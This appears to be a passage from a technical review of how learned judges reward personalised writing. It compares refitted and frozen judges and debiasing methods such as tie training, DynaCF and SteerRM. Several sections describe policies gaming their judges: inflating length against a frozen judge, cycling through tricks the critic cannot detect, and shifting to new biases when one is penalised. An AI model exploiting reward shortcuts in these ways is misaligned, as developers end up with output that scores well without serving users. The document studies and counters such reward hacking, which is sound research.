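PARED normally refits its judge on each new batch of responses. Half the weight goes to the original data and half to responses from the last 30 steps, paired with matching demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues tested whether refitting matters by training the fine-tuned Qwen model again with a judge frozen after its first fit.

Before policy training began, the frozen judge already had positive weights on length and squared length for both audiences, so, setting aside interactions with other features, a longer response always scored higher. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens (word fragments), while the policy's responses grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 during training. By the end, the responses looked less like demonstrations, yet the judge, which had been trained to recognise demonstrations, ranked the policy's response above a demonstration about 92% of the time.

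With refitting, responses grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the judge ranked demonstrations and policy responses about equally. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with refitting beat the policy trained without refitting 84.2% of the time.

The team also repeated the experiment without length among the features. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model.

| Starting model | Features | Frozen judge | Refitted judge |
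|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Eight, including length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Eight, including length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original | Seven, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Removing the length feature protected the policy about as well as refitting did. But a developer has to know which feature the policy will exploit in order to remove it. This is easy with eight named features and much harder when the judge is a language model reading the whole text. Refitting can correct a shortcut that nobody predicted, though only after the policy has begun to use it.

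The length problem was severe only when training started from the fine-tuned model. One likely reason is that this model's responses were already so similar to the demonstrations that the judge could barely tell them apart (AUC of about 0.52). The judge's weights must therefore have reflected small and possibly accidental differences, which the policy then magnified. If so, freezing a judge is riskiest when its negatives come from a good personalised generator.

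### RARO: one model as policy and critic

In RARO, the system described in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), one language model acts as both policy and critic, without a correctness check or a separate judge. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic receives that answer alongside an expert's, reasons about both, and either says which one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. GRPO trains both roles together.

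The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. On mathematics problems, a tie gives the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6. A critic that can't tell the answers apart would average 0.5 by guessing, so it does better by declaring a tie. The policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time.

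The team removed one part at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The full system solved 41.3% of the mathematics problems. Without the tie option it solved 38.6%, and with a critic that saw only one answer at a time, 36.9%. The largest drop, to 35.4%, came from training the critic only on the policy's latest answers, without a store of old ones. The policy then cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and eventually the critic output a tie every time. VARL keeps a similar store. It also skips an update whenever the discriminator is more than 80% accurate, so that it does not get too far ahead of the policy.

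A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO solved 57.5% of the problems, compared with 66.2% for training on a correctness check and 49.3% for the best other method that didn't use such a check. The task closest to personal writing was poetry, with about 40,000 published poems as the expert answers. GPT-5 chose RARO's poem over the poet's in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training was less stable on poetry, and the rewards of both roles oscillated. Cai and colleagues note that some of this could reflect real ambiguity, since several styles of poem may be equally good. They also found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from the critic, which could choose very different answers at different points in training.

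### Whether refitting moves a judge beyond style

A refitted judge has one clear advantage for personal writing. Once the policy uses contractions as often as the customer, the judge can no longer use them to tell the two apart and has to find another difference. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, argue that this works as a curriculum in which the judge starts with superficial cues such as length and formatting, then has to learn deeper properties once the policy matches those cues.

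Their results support this for tasks with right answers. They trained a separate judge alongside the policy, using only correct reference answers and no check. On multiplying four-digit numbers, this worked as well as rewarding correct answers directly. On the puzzle with the alterable test file, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge had produced a better policy after 4,000 steps than training on the check did. Damani and colleagues had found that a discriminator alone barely improved accuracy on this puzzle, but their discriminator was no larger than the policy. Bou and colleagues conclude that the judge's size and the length of training both matter.

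In multiplication, once the format is right, a wrong answer differs from the reference only in being incorrect. A good imitation of a customer's film review could still differ from the original in which flaws it objects to, or in favourite phrases, recurring typos or the names of the customer's children. Refitting the judge should reduce the reward for generally human-sounding prose, because the policy will soon produce it. But nothing in refitting makes the judge favour differences the customer cares about over ones they have never noticed.

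A single user also provides much less data. VARL used over 20,000 human examples for each of its first two tasks, and even PARED's smaller experiment used 500, while a reviewer in LongLaMP has about 34 other reviews. A judge refitted hundreds of times on the same 34 texts could memorise them. Developers would probably need one judge for all users that takes each user's history as input, as Turing-RL's judge does.

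The four systems protect against different failures:

| System | Judge | What it guards against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-RL | Fixed, untrained model that sees the real message | Strongly exaggerated imitations and extreme lengths | Exploiting the judge's blind spots |
| VARL | Refitted discriminator with a correctness check | Human-looking errors and correct but unnatural outputs | Imitation without quality where no check exists |
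| PARED | Refitted logistic model on eight features | Shortcuts outside the features and overuse of any one feature | Ignoring every preference the features omit |
| RARO | The policy itself, shown the expert's answer | Random rewards for equally good answers and the return of old tricks | Unstable training on open-ended writing |

### When the policy matches the user

If the policy writes each possible review with the same probability as the customer, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every text. All the responses in a GRPO group then earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing more from the judge. RARO's tie option keeps the reward steady at this point, but a steady reward provides no learning signal either.

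A real judge will still make small errors, and GRPO can magnify them. Suppose four reviews get rewards of 0.499, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501 by chance. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best has an advantage of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4, the same as if the rewards had been 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Noise then moves the policy as much as a real difference would. VARL and RARO leave out this division, while Turing-RL keeps it.

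A fixed judge would still give a training signal even if the policy matched the user perfectly. Some of the policy's messages would look more typical of the user than others, as some of the user's own messages do. Turing-RL's judge would tend to score the typical ones higher, and training would make them more common. The policy would drift from a perfect match towards a more predictable version of the user, which may be how it reached 0.57 in chat.

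The two kinds of text can still differ when a judge can no longer tell them apart. PARED's judge has nothing to learn once the demonstrations and the policy's responses have the same averages for the eight features, their squares and their products. Two sets of reviews could meet that condition and still differ in most other ways.

The user may also not want perfect imitation. Most of the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues preferred the AI paragraph to their own. If a policy began to write such paragraphs for them, a refitted judge would learn that these writers don't write like that and would lower the reward for the text they prefer.

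## Ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts

Refitting a judge on the policy's latest outputs corrects a shortcut only after the policy has started to use it. Developers can also act earlier, by changing the judge's training data, its loss, its internal representations or the reasons it gives for its verdicts. Researchers developed these remedies for judges of general quality, for which style is mostly noise. A judge of personal writing may need to learn some of that style, and the remedies could remove it.

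### Adding pairs that teach indifference

The simplest method is to delete training pairs in which the winner has the unwanted feature. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested this with formatting. In about 2% of the training pairs, a response in bold or in list form beat the same response without formatting. This was enough for a standard reward model to favour bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. Filtering the data weakened the bias but substantially lowered accuracy on a general benchmark. Filtering would be even less practical with user-versus-model pairs, because nearly every winner has signs of human authorship, so little data would remain.

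Tie training adds pairs instead of deleting them. Moya and colleagues proposed it alongside their analysis of why shortcuts arise. Each new pair contains two equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, and a random draw decides which one to label as the winner. The developer mixes these ties into the ordinary training data without changing the loss. If the judge's margin between the two responses is $m$, the average loss over both possible labels is

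$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is lowest at $m = 0$, so each tie pushes the judge towards giving both responses the same score.

Suppose a judge looks only at contractions, which appear in 80% of the *Titanic* customer's reviews and 20% of the model's. Out of 100 training pairs, 64 have contractions only in the customer's review and 4 only in the model's, so the best weight for contractions is log(64/4) = 2.77. The developer then adds 100 ties, each pairing a review with a copy in which every contraction is spelled out. The version with contractions wins about 50 of them, so the totals become 114 and 54 and the weight falls to log(114/54) = 0.75. With 1,000 ties it would fall to 0.11. If the judge also considered pacing, the ties would not directly reduce the weight for pacing, because both versions of a tied review make the same remarks about it.

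In the hotel experiment, ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the misleading correlation was suppressed and from 64% to 87% when it was reversed. Accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 92%.

The developer needs a way to make ties, and Moya and colleagues describe three. A developer who knows the spurious feature can change it directly, and one who only has suspicions can rewrite responses along several likely dimensions, such as length or formatting. A developer with no suspicions can pair responses written for other prompts, although these usually differ in content too. The language-model experiments cover only known features. A tie can't be more reliable than the judgment that its two responses are equally good. Two commenters on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the research, agreed that ties based on careful but imperfect assessments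 reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality but can't correct errors in the assessments.

Random labels shrink a bias without removing it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating a language model's factual knowledge, instead adds pairs with an opposite bias of matching size. In the example, 60 pairs in which the version without contractions always wins would bring the totals to 64 each and the weight to zero. But 100 such pairs would bias the judge against contractions, so the developer has to estimate the original bias accurately. Even an exact match would not remove a bias that comes from a correlation between style and content.

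Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training lowered performance on translation and summarisation. Two variants that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoided this loss.

### Choosing the most useful ties

Training on a tie has no effect if the judge already gives both responses the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore first trains a model on ordinary pairs and measures the margin between its scores for the two responses in each candidate tie. It keeps the ties with the widest margins, whichever response the model favours, and trains a new model on these together with the ordinary pairs. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions and when few ties are added, this selection reduces reliance on the spurious features on average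 at least as much as any other selection based only on margins. A method that needs more computation, because it also estimates how each tie would shift the model's parameters, did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on a second task.

The researchers tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. On a harder version of the earlier hotel task, the model trained without ties chose correctly only 30.5% of the time when the correlation was reversed. Adding 500 random ties raised this to 74.6%, and 500 selected ties raised it to 92.1%. In the second task, the model had to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and the researchers inserted blue-diamond emojis into both, usually more into the safe one. When they reversed this pattern, accuracy was 59.3% with 500 random ties and 68.4% with 500 selected ones.

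With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on data like the training set stayed at about 98% for hotels but fell from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis. Some loss is expected, because the emojis did help predict the right answer on that data.

Starting from the trained model instead of training a new one gave a misleading improvement. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel data rose to 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for a new model. But the model's margins on unseen ties were wider than before it trained on any ties, which means it had become more sensitive to the irrelevant features. A developer should check these margins as well as accuracy.

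### Changing the loss

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs but give less weight to those that the judge seems to get right because of style. Before training, simple rules produce altered versions of each winning response, with plainer formatting, less padding, a more neutral tone or fewer stock phrases. During training, the judge scores these versions against the same losing response. If the original margin is $m$ and the margins for the $K$ altered versions are $m_1, \dots, m_K$, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

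$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m - m_k| + \mu f, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Here $f$ is the share of altered versions that lose to the other response, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for such reversals. Suppose the original margin is 1.2 and two altered versions have margins of 1.0 and 0.7. The margin changes by 0.35 on average and neither version loses, so the pair gets a weight of 0.65. If the altered margins were 0.3 and 0.1, the weight would drop to the minimum of 0.1.

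Liu and colleagues tested their judges on RM-Bench, which varies the style of good and bad answers. The better answer has the more polished presentation in easy pairs, and the worse answer has it in hard pairs. A 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 41.3% to 50.0% on hard pairs and lost only 0.2 points on easy ones. An 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on hard pairs. Overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% when the team recomputed the weights throughout training. It fell to 66.4% when they computed the weights only once, before training, because an untrained judge doesn't yet have the shortcuts it will later learn.

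DynaCF can find the affected pairs by itself, but the developer still has to know which kinds of style to neutralise. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* requires an explicit list of features. Its method is called PRISM, like the unrelated preference dataset. For a pair with margin $m$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2\sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \phi_j)^2$$

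The similarity score $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses are alike in the listed features and close to 0 when they are very different. Subtracting it makes the judge learn slightly more from pairs that the listed features can't explain. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, this increases a pair's influence by at most about 10%. The sum penalizes any correlation between the judge's score $r$ and a listed feature $\phi_j$ across a batch of training examples.

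On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, a judge trained with this method scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model of the same size trained on the same dataset. The largest drop in any category was 0.7 points. A standard judge's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy, whereas the new judge's scores had almost no correlation with any of them.

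A correlation of zero isn't necessarily right, because longer answers are sometimes better. The listed features include length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. A good judge would presumably reward creativity and helpfulness, so listing them may be a mistake.

### Suppressing features inside the judge

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a trained judge without retraining it. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features. For example, one responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

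To build SteerRM, researchers had a language model write 500 formatted responses and then remove the formatting without changing the words. They selected the ten features of the judge's internal activity that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. Whenever the judge scores a new response, SteerRM sets these features to zero and reconstructs the internal activity from the rest.

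Across six reward models, this method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 7.3 points on average. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where formatting had pointed to the right answer, and by 1.0 point on pairs with matching formats. The method also helped with politeness bias. Adding polite phrases to the worse responses lowered one judge's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the relevant features raised it to 66.0%.

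The autoencoder is essential because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain responses directly from the judge's internal activity also removed information about quality, and overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. Features are also not fully interchangeable between judges. Suppressing the Tulu judge's own formatting features raised its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 68.1%, but suppressing features selected on another judge lowered it to 60.0%.

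SteerRM requires a named style, examples with and without it, and an autoencoder for the judge's underlying model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a judge as it scores responses. It covers five kinds of style bias that can be measured with simple counts, such as the number of characters.

Developers may not always need to identify a shortcut to reduce a model's reliance on it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how the data arise, a model can recover the factors behind real preferences even when the spurious ones aren't measured. This result probably doesn't apply to user-versus-model pairs, because their labels don't record preferences.

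### Checking the judge's reasons

A generative judge can pick the right response for a poor reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure this with a metric they call rationale consistency. They split people's written explanations for their choices into separate points. They asked each judge for its five most important reasons and had another model match these to the human points one to one. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that a judge recovers.

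In one example, a user asked for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred the response that named the product and kept each advert under 100 characters. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response. But o3-mini chose it for its emojis and for a heading that labelled the adverts as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. o3-mini's reasons matched none of the experts' four points, while o3's matched three.

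To train better reasoning, the team used GRPO with a reward that is zero if the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is right, the reward depends on how many human points the judge recovers and how early they appear in its list:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in M} P_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of human points, $M$ is the set of positions of the matching reasons in the judge's list, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. With four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match scores (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its first two reasons match instead, it scores 0.50.

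Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, while a combined reward for verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. Verdict-only training also increased the share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%, and the combined reward reduced this share to almost zero. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained with the combined reward was also more accurate, scoring 87.1% on RM-Bench compared with 84.9% after verdict-only training. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work because the judge's verdicts began to contradict them.

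The results were weaker for creative writing, the area closest to personal reviews. Rationale consistency there rose only from 24% to 25%, although verdict-only training lowered it to 17%. Developers can use this remedy without naming a shortcut, but they need people's reasons for their choices, which are expensive to collect.

### When style is part of the preference

The theory behind tie training assumes that people's preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change, which can be false for personal style. If the *Titanic* customer wants ghostwritten reviews to sound natural, a review with contractions and a copy without them are not equally good, and labeling the winner at random teaches the judge to ignore a real preference. Selecting ties by margin could make this worse, because the widest margins may come from changes to the customer's most distinctive habits.

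Length is a simple example of a shortcut. Suppose two customers write reviews of about 60 words, while the model writes about 200. A judge trained on their reviews learns to prefer short drafts. The developer then asks the model for 60-word negatives, so that the next judge ignores length. One customer writes short reviews only because typing on a phone is slow, and chooses the shorter of two otherwise equal drafts 30% of the time. The other prefers short reviews and chooses the shorter draft 90% of the time. The table shows how often each judge would agree with each customer about such drafts.

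| Customer | Judge that prefers short drafts | Judge that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| Writes briefly for convenience | 30% | 50% |
| Wants brevity | 90% | 50% |

Equalising length gains 20 points for the first customer and loses 40 for the second. When drafts differ only in length, it helps only if the customer would choose the shorter one less than half the time. The two customers' reviews are equally long, so they can't be used to tell the customers apart, but choices between drafts can. A customer with no preference would choose the shorter draft at least 10 times out of 12 only about 2% of the time, so a result like that would be good evidence that the customer prefers shorter drafts. But one person rarely supplies many more than 12 comparisons, which is enough to establish a preference on perhaps one feature.

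Even when length is only a sign of machine text, equalising it may leave other signs. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a similar problem in search systems, which favoured machine-written passages over human ones. The machine-written passages were shorter on average, so the researchers replaced them with versions longer than the human originals. The systems still favoured the machine-written passages on most datasets.

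Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length while training a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model. The model's responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Neither of the last two changes occurred without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend measuring several features in the responses a policy produces after training, because tests on a fixed set of responses can't reveal the problem. The risk may be especially high for judges trained on user-written text, since human authorship leaves many signs that tend to occur together. For example, a judge that can no longer use contractions to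 identify human writing might rely on run-on sentences instead.

### Separating shared style from personal style

A more promising target is the part of human style that most users share. The correlation penalty could target this if each training batch contained many users. Suppose half the users want short drafts and half want long ones. A judge that uses each user's history could satisfy both groups while its scores had almost no overall correlation with length. The penalty would then affect only a preference for short text that the judge applied to everyone. It would still be harmful if most users wanted short drafts, and it couldn't distinguish what a user likes to read from how they write.

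The other remedies don't adapt as easily. DynaCF depends on some pairs being much less sensitive to style than others. If neutralising the customer's tone greatly changed the margin in every user-versus-model pair, every pair would get the minimum weight. Equal weights leave the best possible judge unchanged, so the method would have no useful effect. SteerRM suppresses the same features for every user, including those who want bullet points. A developer could choose the features separately for each user, but would first have to know which ones that user cares about.

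Rationale consistency fits personal judges best in principle, because style counts as a good reason if the user gives it as one. But user-written texts come without reasons, and another person's reasons would not reveal this user's tastes. Asking users for their reasons would probably help, as the annotators' spoken explanations did in the study by He and colleagues, although people can't explain preferences they are unaware of.

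There appear to be no published tests of tie training, Selective Tie Learning, DynaCF, the correlation penalty, SteerRM or rationale-consistency training on judges of individual taste. Some personal judges use related ideas. P-GenRM earns part of its reward for reasoning that covers the user's stated preferences. This is similar to checking reasons, but it doesn't measure the reasons for a particular choice. PersRM-R1 treats a paragraph with a few words replaced by synonyms as still typical of its author, which should make the judge less sensitive to exact wording. PARED's experiment without a length feature showed that removing a known shortcut can protect a policy, but its judges served two broad audiences, not individuals.

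Turing-RL's length penalty preserves personal style, because a user who writes briefly still gets brief imitations. This suits simulating users, but the developer of a writing assistant would need to find out whether users want drafts as short as their own writing.
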